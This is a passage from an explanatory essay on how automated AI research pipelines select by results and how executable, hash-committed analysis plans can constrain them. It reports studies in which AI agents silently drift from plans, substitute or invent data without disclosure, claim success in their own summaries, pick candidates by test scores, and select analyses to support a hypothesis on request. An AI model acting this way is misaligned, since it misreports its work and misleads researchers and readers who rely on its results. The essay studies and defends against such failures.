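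The scores also depend heavily on the grader. With GPT-4o grading, the agent built on OpenAI's o3 model scored 95 out of 100 for this stage and the one built on GPT-5 scored 91. With GPT-5 grading, they scored 72 and 77. Agreement with the human team's verdict is a firmer measure. The GPT-5 agent reached the same verdict for 30 of the 39 claims and the o3 agent for 26, while always answering "replicated" would have been right for 20. Nguyen and colleagues name deviations from the plan as one cause of wrong verdicts, but don't count them. Newer models may well do better.

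In one of their examples, an agent deviated without any error message. While translating an analysis script into another programming language, the agent left out the step that loads the data, and the program crashed. The agent fixed the crash by loading a file called "data_clean", but the original script used "data_clean_5pct". Both files existed, so the program ran normally but produced the wrong conclusion. It would have passed a check that only tested whether the code ran.

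Agents may also abandon a plan because it is too difficult. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave a system of AI agents four machine learning projects to take from idea to paper. When the agents ran into trouble, they tended to replace the specified method with a simpler, more familiar one, which the paper calls "implementation drift". This was among the main problems in three of the projects, and those three failed.

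In one of these projects, the plan called for a tree search, a method that explores branching sequences of actions before choosing one. Training completed less than 1% of the required steps in an hour. The coding agent, Claude Code, then replaced the tree search with a standard method called actor-critic. It said this kept the project's core idea and was far more efficient. In other cases, the coding agent made up settings for the comparison methods instead of looking them up in the plan.

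The agent changed the method because the code was too slow, apparently without regard to which result the change would favour, so this failure differs from p-hacking. The change looks fairly innocent under the first part of the rule for deviations. But the conclusion depends entirely on it, because an experiment without the tree search can't show whether the tree search works. Auditors who look only for changes that favour a positive result would miss this.

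A separate evaluation agent caught the switch. It reported that the method's name no longer described what the code did, and recommended documenting the change. This is encouraging, although four projects are too few to show how often such checks would work. Trehan and Chopra also found that evaluators missed obvious failures when they relied on the coding agent's own summaries, in which that agent tended to claim success. They recommend checking raw logs and data instead. A reader comparing an automated study's plan with its article therefore also needs the record of what ran, unless the plan is itself code that the system must execute.

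## Finding where an automated research pipeline selects by results

A plan constrains only the choices it mentions. In a psychology experiment, those choices are mostly the hypothesis, the sample, the exclusions and the test. An automated research pipeline involves many more choices, often made with nobody watching, and results can influence most of them.

### The choices between an idea and a paper

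Suppose an email company uses an automated pipeline to test whether a new training method makes its spam filter more accurate. As is standard in machine learning, the pipeline fits the filter on a training set of emails, compares versions on a validation set, and estimates the chosen version's accuracy on a test set. The test score is a fair estimate only if it played no part in choosing that version.

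| Choice | How a result can steer it | What the plan has to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | The pipeline tries ten ideas on a small scale and writes up the one that worked | The hypothesis, and a record of earlier trials |
| Dataset | It drops the email collections on which the new method does badly | The datasets, their versions, and the three-way split |
| Metric | It computes accuracy and four other scores, then reports the one that improved | One main metric |
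| Baseline (the method used for comparison) | It tunes the new filter for hours but leaves the old one on its default settings | The baselines, and equal tuning effort for each |
| Number of runs | It repeats the training with new random starting values until the score is good | The number of runs, and how to average them |
| Branch of the search | It develops many versions in parallel and keeps the one with the best test score | Which score decides, and on which data |
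| Verdict | It decides what counts as an improvement after seeing the numbers | A decision rule |
| Paper | It leaves out the failed runs | The results that the paper must include |

Even choices made before the first experiment can depend on results, because other people's published scores show which datasets are easy.

### Two systems tested on an invented task

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source pipelines, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They looked at the choice of dataset, metric and branch, but not at baselines or the number of runs.

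On a familiar task, a language model may repeat a memorized answer or choose a dataset because it is popular. Luo and colleagues therefore invented a task in which a program must learn to accept or reject sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule. A rule might accept a sequence only if it contains exactly three triangles and its fourth shape is red. Because the team wrote the rules, they could control the difficulty and knew the best achievable score.

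Their most important test examined the internal reward, the part of each system that scores finished experiments and selects which one to develop or report. The team collected 20 projects, each with five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then made a second version of each project in which they inverted only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A reward that ignored test scores would select the same candidates in both versions.

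The table shows how often each system chose each candidate, in 200 trials per version.

| Rank on training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, inverted | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
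| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both rewards responded to the test scores, but not equally. After the inversion, The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the highest test score in 49% of trials, up from 0%. Agent Laboratory still chose the candidate with the best training and validation scores more often than any other. The 200 trials were ten repeats of 20 projects, so they provide less evidence than 200 separate projects would, but the shift in The AI Scientist v2's choices is too large to dismiss.

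One might defend the rewards, since an experiment with an excellent validation score and a terrible test score looks broken, and a sensible researcher might avoid it too. But once a system has used the test score to choose, that score no longer gives a fair estimate of how the method will perform on new data. Suppose the pipeline tries five spam filters that are all 90% accurate and scores each on 1,000 test emails. If their errors are independent, the best score will be about 91.1% on average. With 200 filters it will be about 92.5%. The pipeline would report an improvement of 2.5 points without having improved anything. (Similar filters make similar mistakes, so the real inflation would usually be smaller.)

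### Odd choices that were not gaming

To test dataset choice, Luo and colleagues offered each system 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty, disguised their names, and asked it to pick four. When they left out previous best scores, The AI Scientist v2 chose easy datasets 18.0% of the time, close to the 20% expected from random choice. The figure rose to 47.1% when they showed the scores, which were higher for easier datasets. Only about a third of the system's 1,000 research ideas in each condition named any datasets, and the percentages cover only those ideas.

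This may not have been an attempt to make the results look good, since the system made the choice before running its own method, and a high previous score is harder to beat. Still, testing a method only on easy datasets gives little evidence of how it performs on hard ones.

Difficulty had little effect on which datasets Agent Laboratory chose. It took the first four on the list 82.4% of the time with previous scores shown and 79.6% without them. The team shuffled the list for every run, so this didn't favour easy datasets. Outside an experiment, though, a user who knew about this pattern could put the favourable datasets first.

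Luo and colleagues checked whether the systems looked at the test answers by secretly flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a program that had learned the rule perfectly could then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that it had seen the answers. The team found no such peeking in 20 runs of each system. The AI Scientist v2 did report four scores between 97% and 100%, but it had replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data it had made up. Agent Laboratory also replaced the supplied data in two runs, apparently to save time in at least one of them. Its papers did not mention the change, and those of The AI Scientist v2 sometimes left it out too, which would have misled readers.

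The team found no deliberate misuse of metrics either. They gave the systems two equally valid metrics, one giving extra weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to those with many colours, and flipped test labels so that one metric looked worse. When the prompt listed the shape metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it looked worse. When the colour metric came first, Agent Laboratory reported both in 17 of 20 runs and only the one that looked better in the other three. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither metric in 16 of its 40 runs and used its own measures instead.

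A plan that names the data and the main metric would rule out these arbitrary choices as well as the self-serving ones, provided someone checks the plan against what the pipeline ran.

### What an auditor can see

Luo and colleagues then asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for four kinds of fault: poor dataset choice, leaked test data, misused metrics and post-hoc selection. For each kind it judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The team planted some faults by hand because the two systems rarely or never produced them.

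With only the paper, the auditor was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. It caught 32% of the projects with post-hoc selection from the paper alone, and 67% when it also had the logs and code. This makes sense because a paper that reports one good run looks the same whether there were three runs or 300.

Even with full access, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects. Half the projects in the experiment were faulty. If only one in ten journal submissions had a given fault, the auditor would correctly flag about 8 of every 100 submissions and wrongly flag 27, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct. A flag could help an editor decide which logs to read, but it shouldn't be the only reason for a rejection. Newer models may be more accurate.

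### When the user asks for a result

Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 were designed to select by test score. Users can also ask an agent for the answer they want. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents data from the same US health survey and told both to use defensible methods. One had to show that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no correlation. The first reported a small association (p = 0.0006), and the second reported none (p = 0.855).

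The two results conflict less than their p-values suggest. The first agent estimated a change of −0.045 points in depression score for each extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre. In the same units, the second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.06, which includes that estimate. The second agent got its null result partly by choosing a less precise analysis. A decision rule that distinguishes "no effect" from "too imprecise to tell" would have made that imprecision visible.

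*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports a much larger test. Agents built on four language models investigated three questions: whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news hold more ideologically consistent policy views. The researchers fixed the quantity to estimate and let the agents choose everything else. Each agent also received one of five personas, instructions that set its attitude to the hypothesis. One was neutral, one sceptical and one enthusiastic. The other two told the agent to search for the most supportive analysis it could defend, and described the search as a stress test of the data. The stronger of these two also told the agent not to mention this purpose in its report.

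Across 4,946 runs, the share supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the strongest instruction than under the sceptical persona, depending on the question. Whether the persona was sceptical or enthusiastic made only a modest difference. An AI auditor that read each run's full transcript rejected 53% and 57% of runs under the two search instructions, compared with 21–23% under the other personas. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

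The transcripts probably helped reveal selection by results. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), an AI reviewer saw only a summary of each analysis, about as detailed as a typical publication. It passed analyses from agents with opposing personas at similar rates on all four datasets. Reviewers who ask only whether the finished analysis is reasonable will often say yes, because the agent steers the result by choosing among reasonable analyses.

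Bertran and colleagues also cite a working paper by Asher and colleagues, *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, as evidence that models can inappropriately adapt their conclusions to what the researcher seems to want.

### The same estimates with a different verdict

An agent can also give the user the conclusion they want without changing the estimates much. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) separates the design of an analysis from its verdict. The design includes the measures, the sample and the statistical model. The verdict is the step from the estimates to a claim such as "the data support the hypothesis".

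In one study, Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent did the task 20 times under each of three prompts. One prompt was neutral, one gave the agent the belief that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, and one instructed it to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis.

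| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Runs supporting the hypothesis, neutral prompt | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Runs supporting it, stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Runs supporting it, instruction to select | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Estimates significant in the predicted direction, neutral prompt | 18.7% | 23.4% |
| The same, instruction to select | 26.0% | 24.7% |

Under the instruction to select, the share of Claude Code's verdicts supporting the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates changed too little to rule out chance. This was possible because each run produced many estimates. With the neutral prompt, an average run contained 53, of which about ten were significant in the predicted direction. An agent instructed to support the hypothesis can emphasize those ten. Anyone who checked only the estimates would conclude that the instruction had almost no effect.

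Codex barely responded to the same instruction, so this isn't a general property of AI agents. Claude Code followed an instruction to select favourable results, so its compliance doesn't show that it was being deceptive. The problem arises when readers see the conclusion but not the prompt, so Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their prompts along with their code and data.

It is less clear whether a mere hint can set off a search. The stated belief had no detectable effect on either agent's average estimates. But the blog post *claude code 50 claude is holding* describes a study in which agents received slightly different hints about the expected effect of a minimum wage. It describes logs in which Claude Code runs a model, looks at the outcome and says it will try another. The study is unpublished and the post gives no figures, so it deserves less weight.

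*Inference after coding agents* (2026) also finds signs of searching. Its agents repeatedly reanalysed Card and Krueger's study of the minimum wage and fast-food jobs, and the p-values they reported bunched just below 0.05. Most of the bunching came from searching over analyses, including different measures of employment. Habit also contributed, since the agents chose one particular measure 39% of the time even when it wasn't the most significant option. The amount of selection varied with the model and the context, so testing one agent on one question can't establish that a pipeline is safe.

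### Which kinds of selection a plan can stop

Selection built into a reward is the easier kind to stop. For the spam filter, the plan could require the search to compare branches on validation scores and to use the test set once, after choosing the final version. The operator can enforce this by withholding the test emails from the system until then. This works with any reward, because the reward is computed without the test scores.

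Selection is harder to stop when a user requests it, because the same user may control the plan. In the runs by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code always wrote a plan at the start, but only after reading the prompt. With the neutral prompt, 11 plans contained an explicit decision rule, and none of those runs supported the hypothesis. With the instruction to select, eight plans contained a rule. Since 18 runs supported the hypothesis and only 12 had no rule, at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have supported it.

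A rule therefore gave little protection once the agent knew which answer the user wanted. Some rules were easier to satisfy than others, and in one run the agent noticed that its conclusion depended on the choice of summary and chose the more lenient one. The rule has to come from someone with no stake in the answer, or at least pass a review before the analysis runs. Having a program apply the rule also helps, because the agent then can't reinterpret it afterwards.

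Some evidence suggests that agents stay close to a detailed specification. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the documented method of one human team that had studied the red-card data, and let them depart from it where they thought this was justified. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original estimate, but this was only one method on one dataset.

Even a good plan for each run doesn't limit the number of runs. With the neutral prompt, Claude Code supported the immigration hypothesis in 10% of its runs. At that rate, a user who never asked for anything improper would have a 52% chance of getting at least one supportive run out of seven, and an 88% chance out of 20. The user could then submit that run with its plan, code and complete log, and an auditor would find nothing wrong with it. Researchers who use a language model to take measurements, for example by coding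 food diaries, have the same opportunity. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that they can run and revise the measurement before registering anything. A plan can stop this only if it exists before the first run and the user can't quietly replace it with another.

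## Writing an analysis plan that a machine executes

Someone has to interpret a plan written in prose, and that is often the person or agent who wants a particular result. An executable analysis plan is code or structured data that a program can run, including the rule that turns the estimates into a verdict. If the plan calls for adjusting for "relevant characteristics", the program stops with an error because the data has no column with that name. The program applies the decision rule the same way whatever the results are. Anyone who wants a different analysis has to change a file, and comparing it with the original will show the change.

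### Turning a hypothesis into a rule

In *Improving transparency, falsifiability, and rigour by making hypothesis tests machine readable*, Lakens and DeBruine (2020) proposed such plans for human researchers, whose verbal hypotheses are often too vague to test properly. Scienceverse's *Machine-Readable Structure Demo* shows their format, in which a study is a file with sections for hypotheses, methods, data and analyses. Each hypothesis has a verbal description and a set of criteria, such as a p-value below 0.05 in a named analysis. Rules specify which combinations of criteria support or refute the hypothesis, and any other result is inconclusive.

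The psychologist with the treadmills could write her interpretation of the results as three rules:

- Supported: p is below 0.05 and walkers recalled more words.
- Refuted: p is 0.05 or higher and the 90% confidence interval lies between −2.4 and 2.4 words.
- Inconclusive: p is 0.05 or higher and the interval extends beyond those limits.

These rules match her original plan, which doesn't cover a significant advantage for sitters. A human reader could easily miss this gap, but a program that receives such a result has no verdict to return. If she tries the rules on invented data first, she will find the gap before she tests anyone.

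Scienceverse's *machine readable*, an online text of the proposal, also argues that other researchers could reuse the predictions, for example to calculate what share of published results support them. That would help researchers compare registered reports with standard articles, since coders in past comparisons often had to guess the hypothesis.

Code doesn't remove every ambiguity. A command to run a t-test may rely on the software's default for whether to assume that both groups have equal variance, so the plan should also specify such settings and the software version.

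### What CONFIRM fixes before it reads the outcome

*CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents that analyse brain scans. Its system uses a language model to turn a research question into a plan, but ordinary code runs the analysis and determines whether the agent may report the finding.

One of their examples tests whether the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, is smaller in people with Alzheimer's disease.

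| Field of the plan | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Effect | Smaller hippocampus in people with dementia than in cognitively normal people |
| Discovery data | ADNI, a study of Alzheimer's disease |
| Replication data | OASIS3, a separate study |
| Adjustments | Age, sex, total volume inside the skull, site and scanner |
| Declared number of tests | 1 |
| Thresholds | The values that each later check must reach |

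A program checks that the plan has every required field. Before reading any outcome data, it locks the plan and computes a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) points out that a hash doesn't prove when someone wrote the plan. Fixed scripts then fit the models. The language model receives the results only to write a summary, and another check discards any number in the summary that differs from the record.

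Whether the agent may report the finding depends on five checks, which Wei and colleagues call gates.

| Gate | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Search history and multiplicity | The effect stays significant after a correction for every test tried |
| Measured confounds | The analysis adjusts for any difference in site, scanner, magnetic field strength or software that is associated with the predictor |
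| Power | The design has at least 80% power to detect a reference effect, by default 0.3 standard deviations |
| Analytic stability | At least 60% of the alternative analyses listed in advance agree |
| Replication | The effect has the same direction and p < 0.05 in every replication dataset |

The user chooses one of three standards before seeing the results. "Screen" requires only the multiplicity and confound gates, "Replicate" adds replication, and "Full" requires all five gates.

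### Counting every test

A claim about a single brain measure requires a p-value no higher than 0.05/*M*, where *M* is the largest of three counts: the tests declared in the plan, the tests in the agent's log, and the measures the program fitted.

Suppose a claim has a p-value of 0.004. With one declared test and no others on record, the threshold is 0.05 and the claim passes. If the log contains 40 tests, the threshold falls to 0.05/40 = 0.00125 and the claim fails. It would have passed with 12 tests (threshold 0.00417) but not with 13 (0.00385).

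The rule uses the largest count, so an agent gains nothing by declaring fewer tests than it ran. A claim also fails if the search history is unknown.

However, the correction would reduce the treadmill experiment's power from 90% at a threshold of 0.05 to about 50% at 0.00125. It also treats 40 similar versions of one analysis as if they were independent tests. The correction may therefore penalize an agent too heavily for checking its work thoroughly, which gives the agent a reason to keep some checks out of the log.

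### What happens after a claim fails

A failed claim in CONFIRM stays failed, but the agent may propose follow-up analyses. In the main experiment, it had three rounds of up to five proposals each. A validator rejects any proposal that changes the scientific question, the predicted direction, the datasets or the thresholds, or that drops an adjustment from the original plan.

Each follow-up adds to the count of tests. A claim with one declared test and 15 follow-ups has a threshold of 0.05/16, or about 0.003. The program applies the final count to every proposal, so later attempts also lower the threshold for an early success. Proposals that pass remain exploratory until the program tests them on holdout data, which the agent could not use during the search.

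In one case, CONFIRM withheld a claim that older people have larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. The study had processed its scans with four versions of a program, and the version was associated with age, but the analysis had not adjusted for it. The language model proposed three analyses that did. One was otherwise the same as the original, one restricted the sample to people aged 65 or over, and one tested a pattern across six brain regions. The validator rejected the age restriction because it was not among the permitted subgroups. The other two analyses passed every gate, and the holdout data supported both.

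Most follow-ups did less well. Starting from 215 withheld claims, the agent ran 2,971 follow-up analyses, of which 70 passed every gate on the search data. Of the candidates that went on to a holdout test, 17% passed, compared with 7% for an agent that learned only that its claim had failed. Even after the correction, passing on the search data was weak evidence that a candidate would pass the holdout test.

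### How well the gates work

To test the gates, Wei and colleagues assembled 489 claims about brain scans, including 150 controls with a deliberate flaw, such as randomly shuffled diagnoses or groups scanned mostly at different sites. Language models and human experts judged whether the published literature supported other claims in the set. The table shows the share of claims each method accepted in the main comparison.

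| Method | 150 flawed controls | 31 claims the literature supports | 15 claims it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| p < 0.05 in every dataset | 28% | 52% | 13% |
| One language model as judge | 29% | 55% | 20% |
| Panel of three language-model reviewers | 23% | 48% | 13% |
| Fixed rule from an earlier system | 38% | 65% | 40% |
| CONFIRM, Screen | 3% | 61% | 40% |
| CONFIRM, Replicate | 1% | 48% | 13% |
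| CONFIRM, Full | 0% | 48% | 13% |

CONFIRM accepted at most 3% of the flawed controls, compared with 23–38% for the other methods. But the often-quoted 61% recovery rate comes from the Screen standard, which also accepted 40% of the claims that the literature doesn't support. The Full standard did about as well on published claims as requiring p < 0.05 in every dataset.

Full's advantage on flawed controls comes mostly from the confound gate. Without it, Full would have accepted 24% of the controls, about as many as the panel of language models did. Full's low acceptance rate is partly due to how Wei and colleagues built the controls, which violate the requirements that the gates check. Still, the gate's fixed rule used the evidence of site differences more reliably than the language models, which also received that evidence but accepted most of the confounded claims.

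Removing the multiplicity correction from Full changed none of these rates because other gates caught the same claims. This benchmark therefore can't show how much the correction adds when a study also has a replication sample. It should matter more for Screen, which doesn't require replication.

### What the missed claims cost

Full withheld 30 (59%) of a wider set of 51 claims with support in the literature, and 87% of those 30 failed to replicate in the second dataset. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the published effects don't hold in these data. Some published findings are surely false, but a true effect can also fail to replicate by chance. A test with 80% power in each of two independent datasets will detect a true effect in both only 64% of the time.

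Some of the missed claims may describe real but weak effects. The power gate doesn't rule this out, because by default it only checks whether a study could detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. When Wei and colleagues lowered this threshold to 0.1, Full accepted only 14% of the supported claims instead of 41%, because many of the studies were too small to detect effects that weak.

There is better evidence that the verdicts are informative. When the team reran frozen plans on holdout data, 63% of the claims that Full had confirmed passed the replication gate, compared with 15% of those it had withheld.

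In an exploratory project, missing a claim can mean abandoning a good lead, so the Screen standard may be worth its extra false positives. In a final report, I would generally accept more missed claims to avoid false ones. But unlike Lakens and DeBruine's format, CONFIRM has no verdict for "refuted", and a withheld claim may be false, confounded or too hard to test. If researchers publish only confirmed claims, they will recreate publication bias despite their better statistics. CONFIRM records every gate, so they could publish the withheld claims too.

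### Testing one hypothesis in several ways

A fixed count of tests is awkward when each result determines what to test next. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, present a system called POPPER that controls false positives across such a sequence. An agent derives a testable consequence of the main hypothesis, and another agent runs the test and obtains a p-value. The system then converts *p* into an e-value, a measure of evidence against the null hypothesis that there is no effect. Its formula is

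*e* = κ × *p*^(κ − 1)

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, this becomes 0.5/√*p*. The system multiplies the e-values and, at the 5% level, rejects the null hypothesis once the product reaches 1/0.05 = 20.

This works like a series of fair bets against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, each bet returns on average no more than its stake, so the chance of ever turning 1 dollar into 20 is at most 5%. The agent can therefore stop or continue after any result without raising the false-positive rate.

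In one example, POPPER tested whether a gene called ZAP70 regulates the production of an immune signal.

| Round | p-value | e-value | Product reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Test failed | None reported | None reported |
| 4 | 0.00047 | 23.06 | 30.78 |

The final product is above 20, so the evidence is strong enough. It is half of what rounds 1, 2 and 4 alone would give, which suggests that the failed test counted as a factor of 0.5. If the agent had left out rounds 1 and 3, the product would have been about 123, so the guarantee depends on including disappointing tests.

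POPPER also requires each consequence to follow logically from the main hypothesis, in the sense that if there is no main effect, there is no effect in the test either. Language models check this condition, and Huang and colleagues claim only that it holds approximately. The agent must also choose each test without looking at the data that test will use, and base its decision to stop only on results it has already seen. In exchange for this flexibility, a single test would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach the threshold of 20.

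### Errors that an intact plan did not prevent

Otterson (2026) enforced the protocol more strictly in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, which tested whether an AI model from a different company is better at finding gaps in AI-written software tests than the model that wrote them. The experiment's software starts a run only if the protocol is byte-for-byte identical to the version committed in the project's repository.

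An early analysis favoured the other company's model with a p-value of 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶. But an output limit had cut off one model's longer replies, and the automated checks had missed it. An adversarial review of the completed analysis found the fault, and after Otterson fixed it and reran the affected tests, the effect was no longer significant. The protocol also went through ten numbered and logged amendments. A researcher can always commit a new version, so this kind of lock makes changes visible but doesn't prevent them.

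Brain Researcher, a system for neuroimaging, offers several strengths of commitment, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, report case by case:

- **Sealed before the run.** The system writes and hashes a "commitment card" with the question, the permitted analyses and the criteria for success and failure, and then runs the analysis itself. Chen and colleagues demonstrate this on one public example.
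- **Frozen after exploration.** An agent searches first, and the researcher then freezes a follow-up analysis. In one project, the frozen method came from a search with 116 slots for candidate methods, and its main comparison reused people from the same study. Another project tested its frozen hypothesis on new sound recordings, which is much stronger evidence.
- **No sealed card.** In three projects with outside researchers, the hypotheses came from the researchers' own protocols. For one of these, Brain Researcher only audited the finished analysis.

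That audit contained a serious error. The hypothesis was that people with and without schizophrenia differ more in the connections between brain networks than in those within them. After a server fault, a general-purpose coding agent took over and counted every p-value below 0.05 as support, even when the difference was in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Almost all the analyses appeared to support the hypothesis, but under the correct rule only 12 of 24 did. The automated review missed the mistake, and a human found it by reading the code and the results.

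Sealing the faulty rule in advance would have locked in the error. A better defense is to run the plan, before anyone freezes it, on invented data with known answers, including an effect in the wrong direction. Reviewers at Stage 1 could do this in a few minutes. This test wouldn't have revealed Otterson's output limit, which arose when the models ran.

In *Closing the empirical loop*, Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025) used language models to write preregistrations and to check that the planned analysis matched them. Their agents ran a psychology experiment with 288 participants and wrote three papers from the data. The plan for the third paper called for 566 participants, but the paper used the same 288. Human reviewers also found confusing statements about a threshold, which was 70% in the preregistration and 65% in the analysis. A program that read the sample size and threshold from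 the plan would have applied the preregistered threshold and reported the shortage of participants.

### A short plan for one experiment

Suppose the email company from the previous section wants to know whether its new training method improves the spam filter's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. It could write this plan in YAML, a simple format for structured data, and write a small program to carry out each entry.

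```yaml
hypothesis: new method improves accuracy by more than 0.5 points
data:
  train: emails_train_v3.csv
  validation: emails_validation_v3.csv
  test: emails_test_v3.csv
tuning:
  trials_per_method: 20
  choose_by: validation_accuracy
runs:
  methods: [old, new]
  seeds: {first: 1, last: 20}
  max_hours: 3
failed_run:
  when: [crash, time_limit]
  retry: {times: 1, seed: same}
  if_fails_again: drop_pair
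  if_dropped_pairs_exceed_2: return no_verdict
stopping:
  stop_after_seed: 20
  open_test_data: after_last_run
analysis:
  outcome: test accuracy, new minus old, paired by seed
  tests: max(declared = 1, logged, fitted)
  interval: paired t, level = 1 - 0.05 / tests
verdict:
  supported: interval_low > 0.5
  refuted: interval_high < 0.5
  inconclusive: otherwise
report: [all_runs, all_failures, interval, verdict]
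```

A seed is the number that sets a run's random starting values. The program trains both filters from each seed and compares them as a pair. A run fails only if it crashes or takes more than three hours, so a run that finishes stays in the analysis however bad its score. Otterson's second experiment used a similar rule, allowing one rerun of an aborted run before it counted as missing. In this plan, the retry has to use the same seed, so a crash doesn't give the agent new starting values. If the program has to drop more than two pairs, it returns no verdict, because otherwise a method that often crashes would be judged only on its successful runs.

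Training stops after seed 20, even if the result is inconclusive. The program opens the test data only after that, so nobody can stop early because the scores look good.

Suppose one pair fails twice and the other 19 show an average improvement of 0.62 points, with a standard deviation of 0.35. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.45 to 0.79. The program returns "inconclusive" because the interval includes 0.5, even though it excludes zero and an author might be tempted to announce a significant improvement.

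### What has to stay outside the program

The program can't check whether accuracy is a sensible measure. If 95% of emails are legitimate, a filter that lets everything through is 95% accurate but useless. The interval in the plan also reflects only random variation in training, and another set of emails might give a different result. Reviewers who understand spam have to catch these problems in the plan. CONFIRM has the same limitation, because its confound gate checks only the differences that someone has recorded.

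The gate also has to be outside the agent's control. If the agent can edit the plan, the log and the program that compares them, it can make all three agree. In Brain Researcher's weaker mode, where a coding agent runs the analysis, the completeness of the record depends on which tools the agent chose to use. It is safer to run the gate under a separate account that holds the approved plan and the test data. The agent submits its code and gets back the results, but it can't change the thresholds or delete log entries. Someone other than the agent's user should control that account. Even then, an agent with another copy of the data could still run trials that the gate doesn't log.

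## Proving that the plan came before the data

Locking a plan protects readers only if they can check that the author locked it before seeing the data. Publishing the plan at once is the simplest solution, but the email company may not want competitors to read about its new training method, and an AI agent that can look up an experiment's hypothesis may behave differently in it. A cryptographic commitment lets an author keep the plan secret and show later that it hasn't changed.

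### How a hash binds an author to a plan

A commitment relies on a hash, the same kind of code that CONFIRM computes when it locks a plan. The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. The same file always gives the same code, and even a small change to the file gives a very different one. For example, the code for "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

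Suppose the company publishes the SHA-256 hash of its plan, which requires an improvement of more than 0.5 points. If it sees the results and wishes it had written 0.4, it can't swap in a new file, because the new file would have a different hash. Writing both versions in advance and varying their spacing and wording until the hashes matched would take around 2^128 attempts, far more than all the world's computers could manage. Nobody has ever published two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

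### Why a guessable plan needs a salt

Nobody can compute a file from its hash, but anyone can guess the file, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. If the plan is a single word, "improves" or "worsens", two guesses are enough. A longer plan can also be guessable, since a competitor who has seen the company's template might be missing only the threshold, the number of runs and the number of tuning trials. With 20 plausible thresholds and 100 plausible values for each of the other two, there are 200,000 possible files, which an ordinary laptop can hash in about a second.

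The solution is a salt, a long random number that the author adds to the file before hashing it. The competitor would then have to guess the salt as well as the plan, which is infeasible if the salt has 256 random bits. The author needs a new salt for each plan and has to keep it secret until revealing the plan. A salt doesn't make cheating easier for the author, because finding a different plan and salt with the same hash is as hard as before.

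The whole procedure has four steps:

1. To commit, the author finishes the plan, adds a salt, computes the hash and gets an outside party to date it. The author keeps the exact file, with a backup.
2. The author runs the experiment.
3. To reveal the plan, the author publishes the file, including the salt, with the results.
4. To verify it, a reader computes the hash of the published file, compares it with the dated hash, and checks that the date is earlier than the data. The reader can then compare the plan with the article.

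On most Linux computers, two commands do the cryptographic part:

```
openssl rand -hex 32     # prints a salt to paste into the plan
sha256sum plan.yaml      # prints the hash to publish
```

The file has to stay identical, byte for byte. Even fixing a typo breaks the match, so corrections belong in a separate document. If the author loses the file, they can no longer prove what the plan said, and readers can't tell whether the file was lost or the author is hiding an embarrassing plan.

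### Where the date comes from

A hash doesn't show when someone wrote the plan, so the date has to come from another source, and each possible source requires the reader to trust a different party.

| Source of the date | How it works | Whom the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The author's own repository | Version-control software stores a time with each saved version (a "commit") | The author, whose computer supplies the time |
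| A public registry, such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) | The registry stores the plan or its hash and records when it arrived | The organisation that runs the registry |
| A signed timestamp (the RFC 3161 standard) | The author sends the hash to a timestamping authority, which returns it with the time and a digital signature | The authority, to keep an accurate clock and protect its signing key |
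| OpenTimestamps | Servers combine many people's hashes into one and record it in the Bitcoin blockchain | No single organisation, but the reader relies on nobody being able to rewrite the blockchain |

The author's repository is the weakest evidence of when a plan was written, since anyone can set a computer's clock back. Uploading the repository to a public website doesn't fix this, because the old dates are copied with the files. The website may also record when the upload arrived, but the reader must then trust the website.

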